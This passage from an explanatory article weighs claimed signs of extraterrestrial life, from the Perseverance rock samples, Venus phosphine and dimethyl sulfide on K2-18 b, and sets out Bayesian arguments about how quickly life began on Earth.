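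In The Weather Network's *Potential signs of ancient life found in Mars rock sampled by Perseverance*, Katie Stack Morgan, the rover's project scientist, calls non-biological explanations "less likely" given the findings but says the team cannot rule them out. The probability of ancient life on Mars still depends on the prior odds. If the spots in the rock had a Bayes factor of 20, for illustration, someone who started at 50% should now be about 95% confident that Mars had microbes, and someone who started at 1% should be about 17% confident.

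The find's place on the CoLD scale is also open to interpretation. IFLScience puts it on the first step. In 2021 Green and colleagues predicted that Perseverance could reach Level 3 by itself. The Bright Angel evidence arguably does, because the minerals are part of the rock, so contamination from Earth is an unlikely source, and microbes could have made them in a watery lake valley. It does not reach Level 4, because known non-biological explanations remain plausible. Disagreements like this are one reason to doubt that all scientists will adopt the scale. A US National Academies review found that universal adoption of any single scale would be difficult.

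### What a laboratory could settle

In June 2026 the rover team published a closer study of the organic carbon. It confirmed large, complex carbon molecules in Cheyava Falls and in a second Bright Angel mudstone, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. On Earth such material sometimes surrounds microbial fossils, but it also forms in hot springs and is common in meteorites. The study strengthens the evidence that the carbon is there but does not show where it came from.

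Researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory planned to try producing the spots in artificial Martian mud, adding microbes to some batches and sterilising others. The rover scientists expect both kinds of mud to produce spots eventually, but under very different conditions. If so, they could check which conditions are closer to those at Bright Angel. The sterile mud may also react in ways that nobody predicted, which would help reveal non-biological explanations that nobody has thought of, although a laboratory experiment can't run long enough to show reactions that take a million years.

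The most informative test would compare isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Living things often process lighter isotopes faster than heavier ones. Joel Hurowitz told Kuthunur, in *'The metal detector has gone off'*, that he would compare the isotopes of iron, sulphur and carbon in the original mud with those in the vivianite and greigite. A large shift towards light sulphur in the greigite, for example, would support a microbial origin. The rover can't make these measurements, so the rock would have to be brought to Earth. Laboratories here could also identify the minerals from their crystal structure, look for signs of past heating and repeat one another's work. Green and colleagues estimated that returned samples could raise a claim to Level 6 or higher.

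Perseverance has drilled a core, named Sapphire Canyon, from Cheyava Falls, but there is no mission to collect it. In 2025, NASA ended its previous plan to return Perseverance's samples, after the estimated cost had reached $11 billion (Smith 2026, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*). A new team will begin studying alternatives in January 2027. Its final report is due in winter 2027–2028 (Anderson 2026, *Mars Sample Return*). China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, in 2028 and bring material back in 2031. That mission will collect its own samples, so it could find evidence of life on Mars without determining what made the spots in Cheyava Falls.

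### Two older claims about Mars

Viking's positive result came from an experiment called Labeled Release. Each lander wetted soil with nutrients that contained radioactive carbon, and the soil quickly gave off radioactive gas, as if microbes were digesting the nutrients. Soil first heated to 160 °C gave off almost none, as if the heat had killed the microbes. But a second dose of nutrients produced no second burst of gas, which is odd if the soil contained living microbes. The landers' chemical analysers also found no organic matter that scientists could attribute to Mars, which convinced many of them that the experiment had not detected life.

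Later discoveries weakened the arguments on both sides. In 2008 the Phoenix lander found perchlorate, a reactive salt that destroys organic compounds when heated. Viking's analysers heated the soil, so they could have destroyed the organic compounds they were looking for. *Enhancing Mars Life Explorer (MLE) with True Agnostic Life Detection Capabilities* (2025) adds that some organic compounds do not vaporise easily enough for Viking to have detected them. But perchlorate could also explain the gas without life, because radiation breaks the salt down into compounds that could react with the nutrients. Most scientists prefer this explanation, though a few still defend the biological one.

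In 1984 a search team in Antarctica found ALH84001, a Martian meteorite more than 4 billion years old. In 1996 David McKay and colleagues reported several features that microbes might have left in it: globules of carbonate, tiny crystals of magnetite (an iron oxide), iron sulphides, organic molecules and microscopic shapes that looked like fossil bacteria. They acknowledged that each feature could have formed without life, but argued that life best explained all of them together.

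That argument works only if the features have separate causes. In 2001 D. C. Golden and colleagues made similar carbonates, magnetite and sulphides in a laboratory with a single non-biological process, which suggested that many of the features could share one cause. In 2022 Andrew Steele and colleagues traced organic material in the meteorite to reactions between water and rock. Most researchers now think the features are probably not signs of life. Green and colleagues place the original evidence at Level 3, the same level Bright Angel has arguably reached. Much of the case for a non-biological origin of the features in ALH84001 came only after the announcement, as Vickers and colleagues would expect.

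### Phosphine on Venus

In 2020 Jane Greaves and colleagues reported phosphine, a compound of phosphorus and hydrogen, in the clouds of Venus. On Earth, phosphine comes from industry and oxygen-free places where microbes live. Venus's atmosphere should destroy it quickly, so something would have to keep making it. Two telescopes had recorded the evidence, a single dip in the planet's radio spectrum at a wavelength of about 1.1 millimetres. The team estimated the amount at about 20 parts per billion.

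The main question soon became whether the dip was real. Venus is so bright that the telescopes add ripples to its spectrum, and the team had removed these by fitting a flexible curve and subtracting it. Ignas Snellen and colleagues applied the same method to other parts of the spectrum from one of the telescopes, and it produced several false dips about as strong. The operators of that telescope also found a calibration error, and correcting it reduced the phosphine estimate to a few parts per billion at most. Sulphur dioxide, which is plentiful on Venus, absorbs at almost the same wavelength. A search with an airborne telescope then found no phosphine and set an upper limit of about 0.8 parts per billion.

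Greaves's group has since reported the signal in new observations and suggested that sunlight destroys the gas, which would make its detection depend on the time of day on Venus. If they are right, the source of the gas is still unknown. The group calculated that lightning, meteorites and known volcanic processes would produce far too little, while other researchers proposed that eruptions could bring up phosphorus compounds from deep inside the planet. Any life in the clouds would also have to survive in droplets that are mostly sulphuric acid. In 2021 John Hallsworth and colleagues calculated that the available water there is less than a hundredth of the lowest level at which any known organism can grow.

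### The plume of Enceladus

The measurements from Saturn's moon Enceladus are more secure, but they are weaker evidence about whether anything lives there. Ice grains from the moon's ocean shattered against a metal plate in the Cassini spacecraft's dust detector, which measured the masses of the fragments. Frank Postberg and colleagues (2023) found sodium phosphate in a few of these grains and estimated that phosphate is at least 100 times as concentrated in the moon's ocean as in Earth's seas.

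All known life needs phosphorus, for DNA among other things, and some earlier models had predicted that the ocean would have very little. The discovery of phosphate removes one reason to think the ocean is uninhabitable. Phosphate isn't a biosignature, because water can dissolve it from rock without life.

The organic compounds Cassini detected are more ambiguous. Many of the grains it analysed had spent years in one of Saturn's rings, where radiation could have altered them. Nozair Khawaja and colleagues (2025) therefore studied grains that Cassini had struck during a close flyby in 2008, only minutes after the grains left Enceladus. They found some of the same types of compound, which suggests that these come from inside the moon. But radiation also strikes the moon's surface and the walls of its vents, and other researchers have made organic molecules in the laboratory by irradiating similar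 ice.

The plume also contains methane, which hydrogen-using microbes would give off. In 2021 Antonin Affholder and colleagues calculated that known reactions between water and rock would probably not produce enough methane to explain the amount observed. Microbes could produce the rest, but it could also be left over from the moon's formation or come from a reaction missing from the model. The probability of life they calculated depended heavily on how likely they assumed life was to begin there.

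### How much chemistry can do without life

NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission brought back about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023. Bennu is a pile of rubble from a larger body that had salty water inside it early in the solar system's history. In 2025 Daniel Glavin and colleagues reported that the samples contain 14 of the 20 amino acids that life on Earth uses to build proteins. They also contain all five bases that carry genetic information in DNA and RNA. Later that year another team found the sugars ribose, which is part of RNA, and glucose.

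Scientists don't think anything lived on the asteroid Bennu. Many amino acids come in two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from the left-handed one. The Bennu samples have roughly equal amounts of both, as chemistry without life would produce.

Organic molecules are therefore weak evidence for life, even when life uses them. *Diverse organic molecules on Mars revealed by the first SAM TMAH experiment* reports more than 20 organic compounds that the Curiosity rover detected in rocks about 3.5 billion years old, in a different Martian crater. Meteorites could have delivered the compounds. A strong preference for one mirror-image form of amino acids would be much better evidence, but its absence would prove little in rocks that old, because amino acids slowly change from one form to the other.

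### Microbes at most

Scientists disagree mainly about whether the Venus signal exists. In the other cases, the measurements are mostly sound, and the disagreement is about what caused the signals. Better instruments can help with both problems, but even when a signal is well measured, researchers must still work out what lifeless chemistry could produce there.

None of these claims concerns anything larger than a microbe. If Sapphire Canyon proved that Mars once had life, it would be evidence about f_l, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. The strength of that evidence would depend on whether the life had started independently or travelled between Mars and Earth inside a meteorite. It would not directly show how often microbes evolve into intelligent life. Nearly 3 billion years before any animal had a nervous system, microbes on Earth were probably using sulphate in the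 way Hurowitz and colleagues propose.

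## Possible signs of life in exoplanet atmospheres

Nobody can drill into a planet many light years away, so the search for microbes there depends almost entirely on gases.

### Oxygen, methane and disequilibrium

In 1965 the chemist James Lovelock suggested looking for signs of life in the form of gases that react with each other but are found together. Oxygen and methane react in sunlit air and eventually form carbon dioxide and water, so a methane molecule in Earth's atmosphere lasts only about ten years. If nothing replaced the methane, the air would approach chemical equilibrium, the mixture that reactions no longer change, and almost no methane would remain. Earth's air contains about two parts per million of methane, mostly because microbes keep making it, and photosynthesis replenishes the oxygen.

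An atmosphere can be out of chemical equilibrium without life. On Mars, for example, sunlight splits carbon dioxide, which keeps a little carbon monoxide and oxygen in the air. Disequilibrium suggests life more strongly when a gas must be replaced faster than volcanoes, rocks or sunlight could supply it. Methane in oxygen-rich air needs replacing very quickly, so the two gases together are one of the strongest atmospheric biosignatures proposed.

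Oxygen alone is weaker evidence of life, because a planet can build it up without life by losing water to space. The hydrogen escapes, but some of the oxygen stays behind. An ocean the size of Earth's contains enough oxygen to make an atmosphere of about 240 bar. Even if the planet's rocks absorbed 99% of that, more than ten times the amount of oxygen in Earth's air would remain. Planets of red dwarfs are especially likely to have lost oceans this way.

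Carbon dioxide is another possible source of oxygen. Ultraviolet light splits it into carbon monoxide and oxygen atoms, and the atoms can pair up as oxygen gas. On a wet planet, fragments of water molecules help turn the carbon monoxide and oxygen back into carbon dioxide. On a very dry planet, this reverse process is slow, so oxygen can accumulate.

Astronomers could check for these false positives. Splitting carbon dioxide leaves a lot of carbon monoxide, and a lost ocean might leave oxygen so dense that colliding molecules absorb light at extra wavelengths. Methane alongside the oxygen would count against both explanations, because neither accounts for what replenishes the methane so quickly.

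A lack of oxygen is weak evidence against life, since Earth had life for about a billion years before oxygen built up. Researchers proposed dimethyl sulfide, a compound of carbon, hydrogen and sulfur, as a biosignature for planets like the early Earth (Jordan, Tsai and colleagues, 2026, *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes*). The most prominent claim of a biosignature on an exoplanet involves this gas, but that planet is very different from the early Earth.

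### From a dip in starlight to a gas

K2-18 b orbits a red dwarf about 124 light years away every 33 days and receives about as much starlight as Earth. It has 8.6 times Earth's mass and 2.6 times its radius, which makes it a sub-Neptune, a planet between Earth and Neptune in size. Its atmosphere is mostly hydrogen. In April 2024 JWST watched one transit in mid-infrared light, and Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues (2025), in *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*, reported signs of dimethyl sulfide or a close relative. They got from the starlight to the gas in five steps:

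1. **Measure the dip.** The planet blocks a share of the starlight equal to (planet's radius / star's radius)², here about 0.0028, or 2,840 parts per million. The telescope watched for almost six hours, of which the transit took 2.7.
2. **Clean the data.** The detector drifts as it settles, so the team discarded the first 17 minutes and fitted a curve to the remaining drift. Astronomers call this stage data reduction.
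3. **Make a spectrum.** The team divided the light into narrow bands of wavelength and measured the dip in each. The dip is deeper where gases in the planet's atmosphere absorb more light.
4. **Fit a model.** A computer simulated the spectrum for a huge number of possible atmospheres. The main model had 16 adjustable numbers, including four gas abundances, six numbers for temperature and four for clouds.
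5. **Take the gas out.** The team compared how well the model predicted the data with and without the gas. The ratio is a Bayes factor. It averages over all the settings the model allows, so adding a gas that barely improves the fit counts against a model.

The differences between bands are tiny. They depend on the atmosphere's scale height, the distance over which its pressure falls by a factor of about 2.7:

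H = kT / (mg)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, m is the average mass of a molecule and g is the planet's gravity. Hydrogen is so light that the scale height H is about 80 kilometres on K2-18 b, compared with about 8 kilometres on Earth. Even so, each scale height of absorbing gas deepens the dip in starlight by only about 30 parts per million.

The Bayes factor for the two sulphur gases together was about 45. Astronomers often convert Bayes factors into "sigma", and this one became 3.2 sigma. The conversion can mislead, because a three-sigma result normally means that noise alone would produce a signal at least that strong about once in 370 tries. A Bayes factor of 45 means only that the data are 45 times more probable under a model with the gases than under one without them. Someone who thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance the gases were present should now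 put it at about 31%, assuming that one of the two models is right.

That assumption is the main weakness of the method. Welbanks, Nixon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Detecting Gases in Exoplanet Atmospheres*, point out that ten candidate gases can make 1,024 combinations, and that comparing every pair of combinations would take 523,776 tests. Databases list hundreds of gases. A team can compare only a few models, so it may favor one gas because it left out the gas that is actually there.

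### Water that turned out to be methane

The Hubble Space Telescope recorded a strong feature near 1.4 micrometres in the spectrum of the exoplanet K2-18 b, and four analyses attributed it to water vapour, at 3.3 to 3.9 sigma. But methane absorbs at almost the same wavelength. Hubble's spectrum covered too narrow a range of wavelengths to tell the two apart, and one of the four analyses had not included methane.

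JWST's first spectra, which Madhusudhan's team published in 2023, covered a much wider range of wavelengths than Hubble's. They showed methane at about 5 sigma and no clear sign of water. The absorption Hubble saw was real, but astronomers had mistaken methane for water. The agreement between the four analyses had added little evidence for water, because they all used similar methods on data from the same telescope.

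### The dimethyl sulfide claims

The 2023 spectra also contained a hint of dimethyl sulfide. On Earth, nearly all of this gas comes from living things, mainly marine algae and microbes. But the hint was weak, and its strength depended on how the team combined data from different detectors. Detectors can measure slightly different depths for the same dip in starlight, so a fit may shift one detector's data up or down relative to another's. The hint reached 2.4 sigma with no shifts but fell below 1 sigma with two. Dimethyl sulfide also absorbs at some of the same wavelengths as methane and carbon dioxide.

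The mid-infrared transit was a better test because it used a single detector and covered wavelengths where dimethyl sulfide absorbs strongly. Madhusudhan and colleagues began with a model that included 20 gases. Only dimethyl disulfide, which has one more sulfur atom than dimethyl sulfide, stood out. When they removed it, dimethyl sulfide stood out instead, because the two gases have similar spectra. They then reduced the model to methane, carbon dioxide and the two sulfur gases. The Bayes factor of 45 comes from this smaller model, and other ways of processing the data gave values between about 17 and 68. In the 20-gas model, the preference for the sulfur gases was only about 2 sigma.

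The fit implied at least 10 parts per million of one gas or the other, more than 10,000 times as much as in Earth's air. The team noted that three sigma is at the lower end of what scientists usually require and called for more observations.

### Noise, processing or another gas

Some critics doubt that the mid-infrared spectrum contains any features. Jake Taylor tested it against the flat line that an atmosphere with no detectable gases would produce and found no significant difference. Kevin Stevenson and colleagues, in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025), pointed to errors in the detector's individual pixels, which are hard to rule out with only one transit.

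Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b*, combined the mid-infrared spectrum with the earlier near-infrared ones and found that the result depended on how the raw data were processed. When they used the original team's processed data, adding the sulphur gases made the model slightly worse. Luque and colleagues' own processing gave Bayes factors of about 10 to 16 in favour of the gases, well short of the 150 or so that they consider strong evidence.

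They also argued that the mid-infrared features are too large to be real. The features span 300 to 400 parts per million, or about 10 to 13 scale heights, compared with about 200 parts per million in the near infrared. A hotter atmosphere would be puffier and could produce larger features, and the original fit gave a temperature of 422 K. But even bare ground directly beneath the star would reach only 380 K if it reflected no light. The objection is serious but not decisive, because the uncertainty in the fitted temperature extends down to about 290 K.

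If the features are real, other gases might explain them. Dimethyl sulfide's strongest absorption comes from its two methyl groups (each a carbon atom with three hydrogens), which many other organic molecules also contain. Luque and colleagues found that ethane, two methyl groups joined together, fits the combined spectrum equally well. Sunlight readily makes ethane from methane. Welbanks and colleagues tested 21 gases against the mid-infrared data, and none reached even 2 sigma. A simpler model with propyne, a hydrocarbon found on Saturn's moon Titan, fitted at least as well as the one with dimethyl sulfide.

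The team behind the original claim responded by testing far more gases. In *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules*, Pica-Ciamarra, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025) judged about 650 candidates by how well they fit the mid-infrared and near-infrared data separately, and by whether the planet has a plausible source for them. Several molecules fit the mid-infrared data well. The team favours dimethyl sulfide, but judging whether a source is plausible depends on assumptions about the planet's chemistry, which are also in dispute.

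New near-infrared data did not settle whether K2-18 b's atmosphere contains dimethyl sulfide. Hu, Bello-Arufe and colleagues, including Madhusudhan, reported four more transits in *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b* (2025). They firmly detected methane and carbon dioxide, but the dimethyl sulfide signal stayed below about 2 sigma unless they assumed a strong haze. Methyl mercaptan and nitrous oxide had similarly marginal signals.

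The two sides also disagree about how much more mid-infrared data they need. Madhusudhan and colleagues estimated that one to three more transits could raise the signal to 4 or 5 sigma. Luque and colleagues calculated that it would take about 26 ± 13 transits just to rule out a flat line at 3 sigma. JWST can usually observe only four of the planet's transits a year, so observing 26 could take more than six years. The estimates probably differ largely because the teams expect spectral features of different sizes. If the large features are real, they should soon reappear, so even a few more transits would be informative.

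### A survey of ten planets

In September 2026, Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues analysed mid-infrared transits of K2-18 b and nine other planets, using the same method for all ten (*A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*). Three of the four researchers had also made the 2025 claim. They reasoned that a faulty detector should produce similar features in every planet's spectrum, while random noise should produce no pattern.

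One study found that the spectrum of K2-18 b resembles those of two other temperate sub-Neptunes, TOI-270 d and TOI-732 c. Random spectra would match as well only 2% or 3% of the time. None of the three spectra resembled those of the other seven planets in the comparison, which are all too hot or too large to be habitable. The researchers argue that the features are therefore probably due to gases. The matches are some evidence against a simple detector fault, but this evidence is modest because comparing many pairs of planets will produce a few good matches by chance.

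The team then searched for about 160 gases (44 for one planet), adding them to the model one at a time. A gas passed if its Bayes factor was at least 7.4 in every version of a planet's data that they analysed. Complex organic molecules passed only on the three temperate sub-Neptunes.

For K2-18 b they used five versions of the spectrum, two from the original claim and three from Luque and colleagues. Only three gases passed in all five. Their approximate Bayes factors were:

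| Gas | K2-18 b | TOI-732 c | TOI-270 d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimethyl sulfide | 9 to 270 | 2 to 10 | below 1.5 |
| Diethyl sulfide | 8 to 9,000 | 6 to 13 | below 1.2 |
| Chloroethane | 8 to 3,000 | 11 | below 1.3 |

Ethane failed in all five versions, which weakens the case for it, although Luque and colleagues had tested it on the near- and mid-infrared data together. Dimethyl disulfide, the gas slightly favored in the first mid-infrared analysis, failed in the two original versions.

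The five versions all come from the single transit of April 2024, so a detector fault that night could have caused the same error in every version. Passing in all five shows that a result holds up under different ways of processing the data, but it is not equivalent to five separate detections.

The versions also differ in how clearly they depart from a flat line. Random noise around a flat line would produce as much scatter as the original team's two spectra 26% to 38% of the time, but as much as Luque and colleagues' three spectra only about 0.1% of the time or less. The critics' spectra therefore seem to contain stronger features. Real gases could explain this, but so could error bars that are too small.

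Passing the test doesn't establish that a gas is present, either. On the hot giant planet WASP-17 b, the gas that passed was sulfuryl chloride, which nobody has found in nature. Binet and colleagues think clouds of silicate particles are a more likely explanation. On K2-18 b, too, something outside the list of candidates might explain the data better than anything on it. They acknowledge that the evidence for complex molecules is weak and that they cannot identify which ones are present. They also note that the measurements they used of how most of the gases absorb light come from laboratory samples in air, at about Earth's surface pressure.

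Of the ten planets, only TOI-270 d has another mid-infrared transit planned in JWST's next round of observations. K2-18 b does not, so the claim that its atmosphere contains dimethyl sulfide may stay unresolved for some time. On the CoLD scale, the claim has not clearly reached even Level 1, which requires a detected signal.

### Dimethyl sulfide without life

Even a firm detection of dimethyl sulfide would not show what made it. Astronomers have found the molecule in a comet and in the gas between stars, where nothing lives. In laboratory experiments, ultraviolet light has also produced it from methane and hydrogen sulfide.

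Jordan and colleagues simulated this chemistry on K2-18 b with a network of 3,588 reactions. Light breaks up hydrogen sulfide, and a fragment joins a methyl group from methane to form methyl mercaptan. If that molecule loses the hydrogen atom from its sulfur, it can bond with a second methyl group to form dimethyl sulfide.

When light has to remove the hydrogen, the simulated atmosphere contains at most about one part per billion of dimethyl sulfide. This is similar to the level in air over algal blooms on Earth, but 10,000 times lower than the claim requires. Hu and colleagues had proposed a faster route, in which another molecule helps produce the same fragment. In the simulations, this route could produce enough dimethyl sulfide to detect, but only if the atmosphere mixes slowly. The result also depends heavily on the energy needed for one reaction, which nobody has measured. Measuring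 it in the laboratory could therefore change how strongly dimethyl sulfide counts as evidence for life on such planets.

Madhusudhan and colleagues consider a lifeless source of dimethyl sulfide implausible. The molecule lasts only minutes in the experiments, and making it would take even more hydrogen sulfide, which they did not detect. Comets would bring too little, and the heat of impact would destroy most of it.

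But models suggest that life on K2-18 b would also need to release these gases quickly, at 20 times Earth's rate or more. The gases could then build up because the planet's star, a red dwarf, gives off less of the ultraviolet light that destroys them, and because a thick layer of them shields itself from that light. The models assume that none of the gases go back into the ocean.

### An ocean or a deep atmosphere

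The biological explanation also requires K2-18 b to be habitable. Madhusudhan and colleagues think it is a "hycean" world, with a global ocean beneath a fairly thin hydrogen atmosphere. The alternatives are a deep, hot atmosphere with no clear surface, or thick gas above molten rock, neither of which would suit any known organism.

The main evidence for an ocean is that JWST has not detected ammonia, which a deep hydrogen atmosphere should contain and an ocean would dissolve. Molten rock might also explain the missing ammonia by absorbing nitrogen, though perhaps only under special conditions. Hu and colleagues concluded that the planet is rich in water but could not tell whether it has an ocean or a thick atmosphere containing at least 10% water vapour.

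The ocean hypothesis requires clouds or haze that reflect more than about half of the starlight, because hydrogen traps heat and would otherwise make the water too hot. Methane makes this much reflection harder to achieve because it absorbs starlight.

Some of the other evidence fits either kind of planet. JWST has not detected water vapour, perhaps because the vapour condenses into clouds below the layers the telescope can examine. In *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes*, Tsai, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) suggest that the planet's orbit could explain this without an ocean. The orbit seems to be slightly stretched (eccentricity about 0.2), so at its farthest point the planet would receive 1/1.2², or 69%, of the starlight it gets at its average distance. The atmosphere may then be cold enough for clouds to form. The team favours a deep atmosphere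 and does not need dimethyl sulfide to explain the observations.

Methane is ambiguous for a similar reason. In a thin atmosphere above an ocean, starlight would destroy methane, so something, possibly microbes, might have to replace it. In a deep hydrogen atmosphere, carbon naturally forms methane. Lovelock's argument works for methane in Earth's air because the air is full of oxygen, but methane mixed with hydrogen can last without life.

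### What kind of life

The K2-18 b case involves at least three questions: whether dimethyl sulfide is present, whether life made it and, if so, what kind of life. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the gas is present and, if it is, a 10% chance that life made it. The chance that the planet has life that makes the gas is then 3%. Observing more transits could raise the chance that the gas is present to nearly 100%, but the overall chance would still be only about 10% until chemists and climate modellers made progress on the question of its origin.

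If the answer to both questions were yes, K2-18 b would be very important evidence about f_l, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. A meteorite is very unlikely to have carried life between planets as far apart as K2-18 b and Earth, so life would almost certainly have started separately on each.

But the discovery would not be evidence about f_i, the fraction of living planets where intelligence evolves. Microbes can make dimethyl sulfide without more complex life. According to Jordan and colleagues, simple organisms on Earth would have released such gases by breaking down methionine, one of the amino acids in proteins, before the air contained much oxygen. A planet with only microbes in its ocean could have the same spectrum as one whose ocean also contained intelligent animals.

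Oxygen would be slightly more informative, since large, active animals probably need it, but Earth had oxygen in its air for almost 2 billion years before multicellular life became abundant. K2-18 b is a poor candidate for technology in any case. Oxygen would react with the hydrogen in its atmosphere before it could build up, so fire as we know it would be impossible, and a global ocean would leave no dry land. Space Daily's *The search for alien radio signals from K2-18b* (2026) reports that radio telescopes have searched for signals from the planet and found none.

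## How often life begins

With no confirmed life elsewhere, researchers base most estimates of how often life begins on how soon it appeared on Earth. Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago and microbes by about 3.7 billion years ago, perhaps much earlier. This early start could mean that life begins easily wherever conditions allow.

### A random event with a steady rate

Nobody knows which reactions turned non-living chemistry into life, a step called abiogenesis. Statisticians therefore leave out the details and suppose that a suitable planet has a constant rate of abiogenesis, λ (lambda), measured in origins per billion years. The chance of at least one origin in time t is then

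P = 1 − exp(−λt)

If λ is 1, a planet has a 63% chance of producing life within a billion years and a 98% chance within four billion. If λ is 0.001, the chance within four billion years is 0.4%. The real process was probably a long chain of events, and its rate may have changed as the planet did.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, used this model to calculate how strongly an early start favours a high rate. In their optimistic scenario, life had to begin within a window of 3 billion years to have led to people by now, and it began within the first 0.2 billion. If λ is very high, life was almost certain to begin that early. If λ is very low, life probably began only once and was equally likely to do so at any time in the window, so the chance of such an early start was 0.2 / 3, or 1 in 15. The Bayes factor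 in favour of a high rate is therefore about 15.

That scenario assumes that evolution needs at least 1 billion years to get from the first life to people. If it needs at least 3.1 billion, the selection effect is stronger, because the window shrinks to about 0.9 billion years. Spiegel and Turner combined this shorter window with a cautious date for the oldest evidence of life, 0.8 billion years after the window opens. The Bayes factor then falls to 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

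### Why the prior matters so much

Even a Bayes factor of 15 leaves very low rates possible. Among planets that end up with observers, the chance of life starting this early is about 1 in 15 whether λ is 0.001 or 10⁻²², though the lower rate would mean roughly one origin of life in the observable universe. The early date is equally strong evidence against all low rates, so it cannot be used to determine whether the origin of life is rare or almost impossible.

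The answer therefore depends heavily on which rates are considered likely beforehand. Spiegel and Turner tried three priors. One treated every value of λ up to 1,000 as equally likely, which makes a rate above 1 about a thousand times more probable than a rate below 1 before any evidence is considered. Another treated every average waiting time as equally likely, which strongly favours low rates. The prior they preferred gave each power of ten the same weight. With rates between 0.001 and 1,000, this prior left a 12% chance that λ is below 1 once the evidence was included. Extending the range down to 10⁻²² raises that chance to more than a third.

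In 2002 Lineweaver and Davis argued from life's early start on Earth that the probability of abiogenesis on an Earth-like planet is very likely above 13%. Spiegel and Turner later traced this result to a hidden prior that favoured high rates. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, had also found the evidence inconclusive and compatible with life having begun only once in the history of the universe.

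### Estimating both rates together

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, avoided guessing how long evolution takes. He gave the evolution of intelligent observers its own unknown rate and required both steps to fit into T, the 5.3 billion years between Earth's first oceans and the expected end of plant life. He then compared a world where abiogenesis is fast with one where it is slow. For most plausible dates, the odds in favour of fast abiogenesis are at least

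T / (2t)

where t is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. The 2 is there because of the selection effect. If both steps are slow, planets where life starts early have more time left to produce observers, so observers find an early start about twice as often as they otherwise would. If intelligence usually evolves faster, the odds go up, so the formula gives a minimum.

| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | t (billion years) | Minimum odds |
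|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.465 | 0.94 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered structures built by microbes in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.70 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in ancient zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 0.30 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Estimated date of the last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.20 | 13 to 1 |

The last row comes from *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025). Its result was the first to pass the usual threshold of 10 to 1 for "strong evidence". With that date, the odds stay above 10 to 1 however long Earth's biosphere has left.

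Kipping's result is close to the Bayes factor of 15 in Spiegel and Turner's optimistic scenario. Unlike theirs, it doesn't depend on a guess about the speed of evolution, but turning the odds into a probability still requires a prior. Someone who began with even odds between fast and slow abiogenesis should now be about 93% confident that it is fast. Someone who gave fast abiogenesis a 1 in 1,000 chance should now give it about 1.3%.

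Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) showed in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the rival formulas are compatible and differ in which facts they take for granted. They added a term for the fact that observers exist at all. That term counts only against rates so low that we would expect no observers on any habitable planet in the universe. They too concluded that life could be very rare despite its early start on Earth.

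A few researchers think the existence of life on Earth is more informative than this. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Whitmire's argument that Earth was one of many similar lifeless planets before life began, and so is a fair sample of them. But we study Earth only because life did begin here. Even if Whitmire is right, a single example has limited significance, according to the paper.

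### Dating an ancestor without fossils

The last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, is the most recent ancestor shared by all living cells. It left no known fossils, so *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) estimates its age from proteins. After two lineages separate, differences between their proteins build up, and fossils of known age help show how quickly. The researchers used five pairs of genes that formed by duplication before LUCA lived. Both copies in a pair record the same later splits between lineages, so they could use each dated split at least twice. They estimated that LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago, with a 95% range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion.

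Whether the evidence counts as "strong" depends on where in this range the true date lies. For a date of 4.09 billion years ago, Kipping's formula gives odds of 8.4 to 1. The team also combined its analyses to get a broader range, which extends down to 3.94 billion years ago and gives odds of 5.7 to 1 at that date.

Moody and colleagues also inferred that LUCA had about 2,600 proteins and an early immune system, and that it lived among other microbes. If so, life began well before LUCA. *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor* (Goldman and Becerra, 2024) points out that this leaves only 100 to 200 million years for life to begin and become that complex. Early evolution may have been very fast, or the date for LUCA may be too old.

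The date may be unreliable because protein clocks usually assume that life has always used the same 20 amino acids, whereas early life probably used fewer. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues found in *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* (2025) that this assumption makes some very old proteins seem older than they are. Two of Moody's five gene pairs encode proteins in the family where they found the problem. Moody's team got compatible dates when they left out each gene in turn, but that check would not reveal an error shared by all the genes.

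Fossils of single-celled organisms more than a billion years old are also rare, according to *Challenges in Assembling the Dated Tree of Life*, so any date for LUCA relies on extrapolation. A June 2026 study, *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, still dated the split of LUCA's descendants into bacteria and archaea, the two oldest branches of life, only to between 4.4 and 3.5 billion years ago. A split at the late end of that range would reduce the odds to about 2.9 to 1.

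In August 2026 another team challenged the idea that LUCA was a free-living cell. According to Small Things Considered's *Split Origin of Life* (2026), they found that LUCA had only some of the enzymes it needed and proposed that metals in its surroundings catalyzed the other reactions. The ancestors of bacteria and archaea would then have become free-living separately. If this is right, LUCA's date is not the date of the first free-living cell, which may have appeared later.

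### From Earth to other planets

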